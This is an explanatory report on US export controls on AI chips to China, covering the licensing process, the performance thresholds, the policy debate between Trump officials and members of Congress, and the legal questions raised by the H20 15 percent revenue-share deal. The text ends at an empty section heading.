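# Trump's technology deals with China and the effort in Congress to put chip limits into law

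## How the United States controls chip exports to China

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods or technology abroad without government permission. Since October 2022 the United States has used such rules to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, out of China. Since 2025 President Donald Trump's administration has bargained with the controls, licensing sales to China in return for a share of the money and offering concessions on other technology controls in talks with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Members of both parties in Congress have responded with bills that would write chip limits into law. By early December 2026 three of these bills had been cleared for inclusion in the annual defense bill, but none was yet law.

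### Why AI depends on advanced chips

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data. This takes a vast amount of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and so does running the finished model for users, which is called inference. A general-purpose processor does these calculations a few at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands at once. The chips also need fast memory to supply them with data, and fast links to one another because large models run across many chips.

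The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justified the controls on the grounds that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wanted the chips in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, adds the broader purpose of sustaining the American lead in chips and AI and slowing China's progress. These aims can call for different policies, because a chip that goes to a Chinese online retailer may do little for the Chinese army but still add to the computing power of Chinese industry.

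### What the law leaves to the executive

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls on chips. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Trump signed in August 2018. ECRA covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. *Plugging the Gaps on Transfers of U.S. Sensitive Emerging Technology* (2018), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, stressed that the act made the government's power over these goods permanent.

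The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and through ECRA Congress gave much of its power over exports to the president. Under the U.S. Code, the commerce secretary exercises that power on the president's behalf, in consultation with the secretaries of state, defense and energy. ECRA also covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal amount of American content, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). BIS also claims authority over some goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment, which matters because Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan.

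Within these bounds, the executive branch decides which chips need a license, for which countries and buyers, and how strictly officials judge the applications. It can act quickly because ECRA exempts BIS from the usual requirement that federal agencies propose a rule, take public comments and delay its start. When companies complained that the October 2022 controls had been issued without enough consultation, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment. BIS also disagreed with a commenter who said only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule, but it simplified some of the calculations.

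An administration can loosen a control just as quickly. A January 2026 rule that eased restrictions on exporting some chips to China took effect the day BIS published it. ECRA sets some limits on the executive, including a ban on fees in connection with license applications, but it does not list any chips that must stay out of China.

### How a license application moves

A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to China applies to BIS for an export license, government permission for a particular sale. According to the National Law Review, a typical application lists the exporter, the goods with their quantities and values, the buyers and their owners, and how the buyers will use the goods. For AI chips, the applicant must also attach a purchase order or equivalent contract and state the shipment's combined computing power, according to CustomsMobile's online copy of the regulations.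 BIS will generally license no more than the quantity on the purchase order.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, a part of its regulations, sets the timetable for license applications. BIS has nine days to approve an application, announce that it intends to deny it, return it, or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats a failure to respond as consent. If they disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, an interagency body whose chair decides within 14 days. A dissenting department then has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11 days. It has five days after that vote to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which is chaired by the commerce secretary and also votes within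 11 days, and another five to appeal to the president. These periods total 90 days, the regulation's limit for settling an application or sending it to the president.

In practice a case can take far longer, because the clock stops while BIS waits for more information, checks on a foreign buyer or negotiates conditions. An applicant facing refusal gets a letter with the reasons and has 20 days to respond. But a former chair of the Operating Committee, writing for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, said that companies hear the decision and not the concerns each agency raised in private. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that poor information-sharing and limited consultation weakened the interagency reviews.

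The president also has a larger role than the formal appeals process suggests. Because the commerce secretary exercises the president's own authority, a president who cares about a sale can decide whether to allow it without waiting for an appeal to reach him.

The outcome of a license application depends heavily on the standard that officials apply. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits. The Congressional Research Service reports that some lawyers regard a presumption of denial as "effectively barring" exports, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in 2023 that officials may still approve individual sales under it. The standard also affects how many companies apply. The BIS rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing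 Commodities* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 move to case-by-case review will bring in 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval. An administration can therefore open or close a market by changing the standard while the chip stays on the control list.

The last published figures on export licensing, reported in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, are from fiscal 2023, when BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85 percent of them. These figures cover every kind of dual-use product and every destination, so they are a poor guide to approvals of AI chips for China. The same article reports that soon after Trump returned to office, licensing officers were told to stop processing all applications, and that the pause lasted months. Here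 too, the executive branch changed what companies could sell without changing any rule.

### The controls from October 2022 to January 2025

Trump's first administration relied mainly on blacklisting companies, such as the telecommunications maker Huawei, by putting them on the Entity List, which names foreign firms that Americans may not supply with specified goods without a license. Under President Joe Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to controlling the technology itself. On October 7, 2022, it restricted the sale to China of chips above certain performance thresholds and of the machines for making advanced chips.

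The thresholds covered Nvidia's leading products, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The chips could still do a great deal of arithmetic, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used H800s for its language model.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by replacing the earlier test with a measure called total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, which determines how precisely the chip represents numbers. Multiplying by the number of bits makes speeds at different precisions comparable. For example, a chip that does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit operations gets the same score for both.

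The H200, a successor to the H100, for example, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 990 times 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar, independent estimate by the news site TechCrunch that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or 16,000 TPP each.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Position |
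|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 148 trillion | about 2,400 | Nvidia designed it for China under the 2023 limits |
| H200 | about 990 trillion | about 15,800 | Trump agreed in December 2025 to let China buy it |
| Blackwell (B200) | about 2,250 trillion | about 36,000 | The administration has not allowed its sale to China |

The main threshold in the 2023 rule was a TPP of 4,800. BIS also limited performance density, which relates TPP to the size of the chip, so that a company could not escape the TPP limit by dividing one large processor into several small, dense ones. The H20 fell below both limits. Measured by TPP, the H200 is between six and seven times as powerful as the H20, and the B200 is more than twice as powerful as the H200. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000. The H200 is under that limit and the B200 is over it.

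Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's arithmetic but not its memory. Nvidia gave the H20 fast memory and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, optimized it for inference, so the chip is more useful for running trained models than its TPP indicates.

The 2023 rule also applied the controls worldwide to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the license requirement by having its chips delivered to a subsidiary in another country. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and put 140 more Chinese or Chinese-linked companies on the Entity List.

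Days before Biden left office in January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Direct sales to China already faced a presumption of denial, so the rule focused on other countries, where Chinese companies might obtain chips or computing power through intermediaries. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners faced no license requirement, and most other countries faced licensing and caps on the total computing power they could import. China, Russia and North Korea stayed under a presumption of denial. The rule also controlled the unpublished weights of the most advanced American models. Weights are the learned numbers that determine a model's output.

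Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Nvidia and AMD opposed the rule, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signaled to 120 countries that they could not count on the United States for AI. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The department told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule until BIS could formally revoke it. The older controls on China stayed in place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS formally revoked the rule only in November 2026, and acknowledged then that nobody had ever enforced it.

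### Regulations, committees and the defense bill

Every chip limit described above is a regulation, so a president can relax it without a vote in Congress. Congress voted on ECRA, but not on the 2022 thresholds, the change to TPP or the Diffusion Rule. A year before Trump returned to office, the Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) complained of this weakness in a report on BIS. It credited both the Trump and Biden administrations with tightening the controls and argued that Congress now had to write the controls into law. The Congressional Research Service later included among Congress's options turning the BIS rules issued since 2022 into statute, which would make it harder for China or the chip industry to get them weakened.

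The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee are responsible for export controls and would normally handle such a bill. The House committee considered an early text of ECRA, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5040* (2018), in April 2018. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) names Andy Kim of New Jersey as the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking subcommittee that oversees export controls. A bill that clears its committee still needs a floor vote in each chamber, and many never get one.

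Congress can also pass chip limits as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets military policy and authorizes the Pentagon's programs. Legislators attach other measures to it because Congress passes it every year. ECRA became law as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2019. The House and Senate armed services committees write the bill, so a chip provision attached to it depends on their leaders as well as the leaders of the Foreign Affairs and Banking committees.

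## The AI Action Plan and the argument over selling chips in a race

The White House's AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, published in July 2025, called for more exports of American AI and tighter controls on chips. About a week earlier, the administration had agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. Officials defended the sales as a way to win a technological race with China, but lawmakers in both parties argued that the chips would help China get ahead.

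### What the plan recommends

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with the claim that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. Three presidential advisers signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios (science), David Sacks (AI and cryptocurrency) and Marco Rubio (national security). They wrote that whoever had the largest "AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, and they compared the contest to the space race. The plan recommends actions to federal agencies, so it changed no rules by itself.

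The plan aims to export the full American "technology stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), AGORA's copy of the text, argues that these countries will turn to America's rivals if the United States does not meet their demand. The Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose complete packages. The State Department and federal lenders such as the Export-Import Bank would then help arrange deals that meet American security requirements.

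On controls, the plan starts from the premise that advanced computing power is essential to both the economy and new military capabilities, so the United States should deny it to "foreign adversaries". Several recommendations follow:

- Commerce and White House offices should work with industry on features that verify where advanced chips are, to make sure that none are in "countries of concern".
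- Commerce should work with intelligence officials to spot countries through which buyers divert chips, and check more often on buyers there, especially where BIS has no officer of its own.
- Commerce should control more of the component systems inside chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies already control the major machines but not many of their parts.
- Allies should adopt American controls and not "backfill", which means selling China what American companies may not. If they do backfill, Washington should use tariffs and its claim over foreign goods made with American technology to bring them into line.

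The AI Action Plan's section on export controls does not name a chip or set a performance limit for sales to China. News coverage at the time, including BusinessGhana's *Trump's AI Action Plan aims to block chip exports to China*, pointed out how little detail the section gave.

### One race, two policies

The introduction to the plan leaves open what winning would mean. The remark about the largest ecosystem suggests market share, so that America wins if most of the world builds on its products. Trump's statement at the front of the document calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, which suggests a lead in capability. For most countries both goals support the same policy, because selling chips to an ally spreads American technology without strengthening a rival. The goals conflict in China, where a chip sale adds to Nvidia's market share but also to the computing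 power of America's main competitor.

The plan deals with this by dividing the world into partners, who should get American AI, and adversaries, who should not. Sacks at one point made the same distinction, saying that "restricting China makes sense" but that the United States had to win the rest of the world, according to Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*. The H20 decision blurred that distinction by using the argument for selling to allies to justify sales to China as well, at least of weaker chips. Sacks responded that the United States was not selling China its "latest and greatest" chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025).

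Supporters of stricter limits have used the same language. In 2026, when Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill to restrict chip sales, he described an "AI arms race" with the Chinese Communist Party. The announcement, the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), also cited the Action Plan to support the bill's faster exports to allies, so both sides could claim to be carrying out the president's plan.

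### The case for selling

The officials who defended the sales assumed that China would make good AI chips whatever the United States did. In June 2025 Sacks put China about two years behind in chip design, according to TechSpot's *US tech czar warns China is only two years behind*. He said Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could become a formidable competitor even with weaker products, because many uses of AI do not need the latest hardware. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that China was "more than capable of building their own", as Quartz reported. If so, a ban would only delay China and would push Chinese customers toward Huawei.

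Developers write and tune their programs for particular chips, and for Nvidia's chips they do so with CUDA, the company's programming platform. A developer who moves to Huawei has to adapt and retest that code and learn new tools. The longer Chinese developers work with American chips, the harder it becomes for them to switch. Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", as Rabello reported in *Lutnick* (2025). He said the United States should stay one step ahead of what China could build, and that this meant selling it Nvidia's "fourth best" chip.

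Sacks was more concerned with Huawei's sales. When a customer buys from Nvidia instead of Huawei, Huawei has less money for its next chip and fewer users to find faults in its chips. He expected this to make it harder for Huawei to win customers in other countries too.

Supporters of sales also argue that Chinese revenue helps pay for American research, but this is the least developed part of their case. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, left it out of the principles he presented to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026. Huang (2026) argued in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and in the greatest numbers. The research argument holds only if Nvidia would spend less on research without its Chinese customers. If its research budget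 kept growing after sales to China stopped, that would be evidence against the argument.

The argument about dependence assumes that Chinese companies are free to buy what they prefer, and events since July 2025 have weakened that assumption. Beijing told technology companies to halt H20 orders after Lutnick's "addicted" remark, which Chinese leaders called insulting, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Tom's Hardware. That September, Sacks wrote that China was "not desperate for our chips", in a post quoted by Webull. In December, days after Trump agreed to H200 sales, Sacks said that China was "rejecting our chips", and he was no longer sure that the strategy would work, as Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported. He thought China was rejecting them because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors, according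 to a reprint of the story by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping the licensed H200s because of Beijing's limits on imports, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026).

The argument may still be right about developers, since Beijing would have little reason to restrict imports if Chinese companies already preferred Huawei's chips. But a government that foresees the dependence can refuse it, and Lutnick had said on television that dependence was the aim. Sacks took China's refusals as a reason to move faster elsewhere, and warned that "excessive bureaucratic delays" in approving exports were a gift to Huawei. That is a good reason to sell to other countries, but it does little to support selling to China.

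Nvidia's sales to China take business from Huawei only if Huawei has more chips than it can sell. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales just add to China's computing power. Evidence that Huawei had unsold chips while Nvidia was shipping to China would support Sacks's argument, and evidence that Huawei's customers were waiting for chips would weaken it.

### The case for withholding

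The lawmakers who opposed the sales began their argument with China's shortage of computing power. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick three days after the CNBC interview. He argued that the H20 significantly outperformed anything that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers could then produce (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). On this view, the sales gave Chinese companies computing power they could not have bought at home. Moolenaar also reminded Lutnick of the promise Lutnick had made at his confirmation hearing to stop China from using American tools to compete with the United States.

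Moolenaar also used market share to argue against the sales. S&P Global quotes him as calling the training of Chinese AI systems on H20s a "strategic threat" to American technology companies, since it would help China take global market share in AI models. Sacks and Lutnick had meant market share in chips. A sale can raise America's share of the chip market while lowering its share of the market for AI models.

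Another argument against selling chips to China is that a sale cannot be undone. The government can refuse the next license, but it cannot recover chips already in a Chinese data center, where they can keep working for years, or a model that a Chinese company has already trained on them. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made a related argument when she co-sponsored Banks's bill. She said that China uses the technology America exports, copies it and then puts American companies out of business.

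Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared chips to weapons and wanted Congress to review chip exports much as it reviews foreign arms sales. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, he said Huang could sell as many chips as he liked if they were only for Xbox games, but they were about "the future of military warfare". Sacks opposed Mast's bill, endorsing a post that said it would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China.

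The case for withholding chips depends on China being unable to make up the shortage itself. Moolenaar's comparison with Huawei dates from July 2025, and it will weaken as Chinese chips improve. Even Sacks, who thought Nvidia had a substantial lead, noted that Huawei was making up for weaker chips by linking them in large clusters. Clustering uses more chips and electricity for the same work, so it helps only as far as China can supply both. If Chinese companies matched the best American models using only Chinese chips, that would be strong evidence that withholding no longer achieved much.

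The controls also have to work. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said at a December 2026 hearing that Chinese developers were reportedly using advanced American chips over the internet in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. "Losing this race is not an option," he said, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Warren alleged at the same hearing that Nvidia had sold chips to Chinese military companies. Huang admitted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but said Nvidia had complied with the controls, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

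Smuggling is evidence that chips are getting past the controls, which weakens the case for withholding them if the quantities are large. It also suggests that Chinese buyers want American chips badly enough to break the law, which counts against Sacks's claim that China is not desperate. Scott and Warren concluded that the government should enforce the controls more strictly. Moolenaar said Nvidia's conduct had "endangered America's lead in the AI race", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

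Sacks feared that Chinese developers who moved to Huawei would not come back, while Moolenaar feared that chips sold to China would permanently strengthen its AI industry. Sacks's concern matters less if Beijing is determined to move its companies to Huawei anyway, and its behavior since 2025 suggests that it is.

### Whose chips should set the limit

Moolenaar accepted part of the argument for dependence. In August 2025 he sent Lutnick a compromise that he called a "rolling technical threshold" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The United States would sell China only chips that were at most marginally better than the best China could make in commercially relevant quantities. It would also hold China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's. Moolenaar argued that this would keep China dependent on American hardware while limiting its most advanced AI work.

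Lutnick's "fourth best" formula would improve the chips on offer every time Nvidia releases a new generation, even if Huawei has made no progress, while Moolenaar's proposal would improve them only when China's own chips do. Lutnick's other stated aim, to stay one step ahead of what China can build, is much closer to Moolenaar's test than to his own formula.

The 10 percent cap would be harder to apply. If America had 1,000 units of computing power, China could have 100 in total. If Huawei's chips supplied 80 of them, the United States could license only another 20, minus any smuggled chips, so officials would need good estimates of Huawei's output and of smuggling. As Huawei grew, the cap would leave less room for the American sales meant to keep China dependent. Eventually China could pass 10 percent with its own chips, and no export rule could prevent that.

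### Trump on the American lead

Trump has usually described the race by how far ahead the United States is. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, he told reporters that America was leading by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two. He said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that he did not want to open American AI up to China because the leader in a race should not do so. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* does not include an explanation from him of how he measured the lead. His argument against sharing AI could also support withholding chips. A lead of a year or so is also short compared with a chip's working life, so an H200 sold today could still be training Chinese models after the lead had disappeared.

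By November his administration was acting on both arguments. It still allowed H200 sales but tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers in other countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he was frustrated by how long Lutnick's department was taking to restrict certain Nvidia exports to China, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

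On a trip to China that month, Trump told Fox News that he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips there in "two years or three years", because by then the company would have something better. According to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*, he called the chips he had already allowed "semi-obsolete". Kanchwala reported in *'We Want To Protect Our Geniuses'* (2026) that before the December hearings he also said two forthcoming Nvidia chips would make Blackwell obsolete.

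This is the "fourth best" logic again, which sets the limit relative to Nvidia's newest product. But Blackwell will be just as fast after Nvidia releases a better chip, and how much it would add to China's computing power in 2028 depends on what Huawei can make by then. Under Moolenaar's test, Nvidia could sell Blackwell to China only once a Chinese company was making something almost as good.

Trump's estimate somewhat helped lawmakers who wanted to ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months, because he described a longer wait than they did. But he was describing his own plans, which he could change. His term ends in January 2029, so a two-year wait would leave the decision to him and a three-year wait would leave it to his successor.

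## The H20 licenses and the 15 percent revenue share

The H20 was the first AI chip for which the Trump administration asked for a share of the sales. Between April and August 2025, the administration restricted the chip, promised to license it, and then announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from Chinese buyers. Lawyers quickly pointed to a statute and a clause of the Constitution that seemed to forbid the payment.

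### From restriction to license

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send the H20 to China, to other countries under an American arms embargo, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of them. On April 14 it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) disclosed both notices to investors and said the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the restriction also covered the MI308, a comparable chip from AMD.

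The H20 was below the TPP limit, so BIS needed another way to define the restriction. The notice to Nvidia covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth (how fast it reads its memory), its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips), or a combination of the two. Both speeds matter in a supercomputer, where thousands of chips work on one problem. BIS imposed the requirement through "is-informed" letters, which tell individual companies that they need a license and take effect without a published rule.

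Nvidia first expected the restriction to cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold chips and purchase commitments. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion. AMD took a charge of about $800 million.

In June, when members of Congress asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent whether the administration was easing controls on China, he cited the H20 restriction and said the administration had "done just the opposite". On July 14, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licenses would be granted. Bessent gave two explanations the next day, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*. He said the United States could sell the H20 if Huawei or another Chinese company already had an equivalent chip, and suggested that one did. He also said the restriction had been a "negotiating chip" in that year's trade talks. Neither explanation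 addressed the supercomputer risk that the government had cited in April.

The license requirement stayed in place, but the government became willing to approve applications, which it began reviewing in late July. By the time Huang visited the White House on August 8, BIS was starting to issue licenses.

Trump told reporters on August 11 that when Huang asked him to lift the restriction, he replied, "I want you to pay us as a country something". He asked for 20 percent of the H20 revenue, and Huang talked him down to 15 (Ruwitch, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*). Trump defended the sale by calling the H20 an old chip that China already had under a different name. White House officials confirmed that the deal also covered AMD, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump’s chip deal sets new pay-to-play precedent for U.S. exporters*.

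### What existed on paper

News reports described the 15 percent share as a condition of the licenses, and in practice it may have been, but a BIS official told a reporter that the licenses did not list it as one. The announcement surprised bureau officials, and some of the bureau's lawyers learned of the arrangement from the press, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*.

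This affects how the government could have enforced the deal. A company that breaks a written condition violates its license, and BIS can penalize it. If Nvidia had declined to pay, BIS would have had no such violation to cite. It could have pressed for payment by refusing Nvidia's next application or withdrawing licenses it had already granted.

On August 27, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that U.S. officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent of the revenue from licensed H20 sales but had published no regulation requiring it. There was therefore no public rule on when the payments were due, which agency would collect them, or how to calculate the revenue. Nvidia also warned investors that a request for a share "may subject us to litigation", Fortune (2025) reported.

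AMD used almost the same wording about its MI308 sales in its annual report for 2025, first filed on February 4, 2026. The government had still not issued a regulation six months after Trump's announcement.

### What the companies sold and paid

Kress said Nvidia had shipped no H20s under its new licenses by August 27, so it had no licensed revenue to share. Some Chinese customers had received licenses, but Kress cited unresolved "geopolitical issues", and Beijing was discouraging purchases. Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s that quarter to a customer outside China that the restriction did not cover. The 15 percent applied only to licensed sales, so Nvidia owed no share of that revenue.

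AMD got further and began shipping MI308 chips to China under license in the fourth quarter of 2025, after recording no revenue from such shipments in the third, according to its *Form 10-K/A*. It also reversed about $360 million of its earlier charge, which left a net loss of about $440 million on the restricted chips. AMD's discussion of its 2025 results gives no amount for any payment to the government, and its explanation of its profit margin lists the inventory charges but no revenue share. This is weak evidence that AMD paid nothing, because a payment might have been too small to list separately. But AMD's account of the year does not support the idea that the deal had become a significant source of public money.

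Estimates of what the deal could have been worth most often use Nvidia's quarter ending in April 2025. Computer Weekly reported that Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the license requirement and said the requirement kept it from shipping another $2.5 billion. On the combined $7.1 billion, the government's 15 percent share would have been about $1.1 billion, leaving Nvidia about $6.0 billion, compared with the $4.6 billion it actually received. At the 20 percent Trump first wanted, the government's share would have been about $1.4 billion.

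The example is hypothetical, since the deal did not exist that quarter and Nvidia owed nothing on the $4.6 billion. Kress's estimate for the following quarter is a better guide to what the government could expect in August. She estimated that Nvidia might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s if the political problems eased, and the government's share of that would have been $300 million to $750 million.

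A share of revenue also costs a company more than the same share of profit. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $50 to make, paying the government $15 takes 30 percent of the $50 gross profit. Analysts at the investment research firm Bernstein estimated that the payment could cut the gross margin on the chips by 5 to 15 percentage points, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia, AMD To Hand Over 15% Of China AI Chip Revenue*.

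### The fee ban and the Export Clause

Under ECRA, "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export administration at the Commerce Department under Biden, said this made the legal authority for the deal "murky", even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process.

The government could argue for a narrow reading, in which ECRA bans only charges for handling an application, such as a filing fee. The 15 percent would be owed only on later sales, so a company that sold nothing to China would pay nothing. A challenger would answer that "in connection with" is a broad phrase, and that Trump said he asked for the money because he was giving Nvidia a "release" from the restriction. It would be hard to describe a payment for that release as unconnected with the application for it. The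 Congressional Research Service analyzed the same words in 2026, when the administration attached a 25 percent tariff to the H200, and found no court decisions interpreting them.

The constitutional objection rests on the Export Clause, which bars the federal government from imposing any tax or duty on goods exported "from any State". The Supreme Court has applied it strictly. In United States v. IBM (1996), IBM had paid a federal tax on insurance premiums for goods it was shipping abroad. The tax applied to other insurance policies as well, but the Court held that Congress could not apply even a general tax to goods in the course of export.

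United States v. U.S. Shoe (1998) concerned a charge of 0.125 percent of cargo value that the government used to maintain harbors. The government called it a user fee, meaning a payment for a service. The Supreme Court agreed that the Export Clause allows genuine user fees but ruled unanimously that this charge was a tax, because the value of a ship's cargo is a poor measure of how much the ship uses a harbor.

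The Court does allow general taxes that exporters pay along with everyone else, such as a tax on a company's whole net income. The 15 percent share, by contrast, applied to two companies' sales of particular chips to one country, and only because the chips were going there. Its rate was 120 times that of the tax in U.S. Shoe. Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said that "15% of sales revenue is about a standard a tax as it comes", according to the Associated Press' *We negotiated a little deal* (2025). He did not expect the arrangement to last.

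### The possible defenses

One defense is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay. A gift to the government is not a tax, and the government had no duty to license the chips. But by Trump's own account the payment was a condition of the licenses, and a company that must pay or lose a market worth billions of dollars has little freedom to refuse. Courts have often held that the government may not use a benefit it could withhold to get around a constitutional limit. It is less clear whether a company can waive the Export Clause by agreement, so the companies' consent helps the government's case somewhat but does not settle it.

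The user-fee defense is weaker. TechTarget noted that the United States allows fees for permits and for costs associated with exports. But such a fee must bear some relation to the service, and reviewing an application to sell $1 billion of chips does not take a thousand times as much work as reviewing one for $1 million. If the 15 percent was a fee for processing licenses, it was also the kind of fee that ECRA most plainly bans. Otherwise, the government would have to name another service that the companies were buying.

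The government's best answer to the constitutional objection is that the clause protects goods exported "from any State", and Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan. If an H20 went directly from Taiwan to a Chinese customer, it was not exported from any American state. A challenger could reply that the Court has extended the clause to services closely tied to exporting, and that the seller is an American company. But the insurance in the IBM case covered goods leaving the United States, and applying that reasoning to goods that never entered the country would extend it considerably.

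Making the H20 in Taiwan does not exempt it from ECRA, which also covers some foreign-made goods. Nvidia needed a BIS license to ship the chip from Taiwan, and ECRA's fee ban applies to that application just as it would to one for a shipment from California.

Even if the deal survived both prohibitions, the executive branch would have to show its power to collect the money, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought there was "a very good chance" that courts would strike the arrangement down because it was unclear what authority the administration was using. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in Learning Resources v. Trump that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use for sanctions, does not authorize tariffs. The ruling concerned charges on imports,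 but it makes that act a poor basis for a charge on exports.

### Who could have sued

A federal court will hear a case only if the person bringing it has standing, which requires a concrete injury that a ruling could remedy. IBM and U.S. Shoe had standing because they had paid the charges and wanted their money back. As of late August 2025, Nvidia had shipped nothing under its licenses, so it had no payment to recover.

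Nvidia and AMD also had little reason to sue after they started paying. If a court struck down the 15 percent share, the government could refuse the licenses. On $7.1 billion of sales, a successful lawsuit might have saved Nvidia $1.1 billion and put the other $6.0 billion at risk. Peter Harrell, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, did not expect either company to challenge a deal it had agreed to.

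Shareholders could complain that executives had given away revenue, but their claim would be against the company, and they too might prefer 85 percent of the revenue to no sales. In January 2026, two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware over the later H200 arrangement. They argued that ECRA forbids such payments but asked only for access to company records.

Members of Congress would also have struggled to show standing, since courts rarely treat the breach of a statute as a personal injury to the legislators who passed it. A better plaintiff would be an exporter that lost its license for refusing to pay. Harrell predicted that other exporters would eventually sue if export fees became routine, but in August 2025 few companies wanted to be the first. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Semiconductor Industry Association, both critics of Trump's tariffs, said nothing about the deals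 on the day Trump confirmed them.

### The letters from Congress

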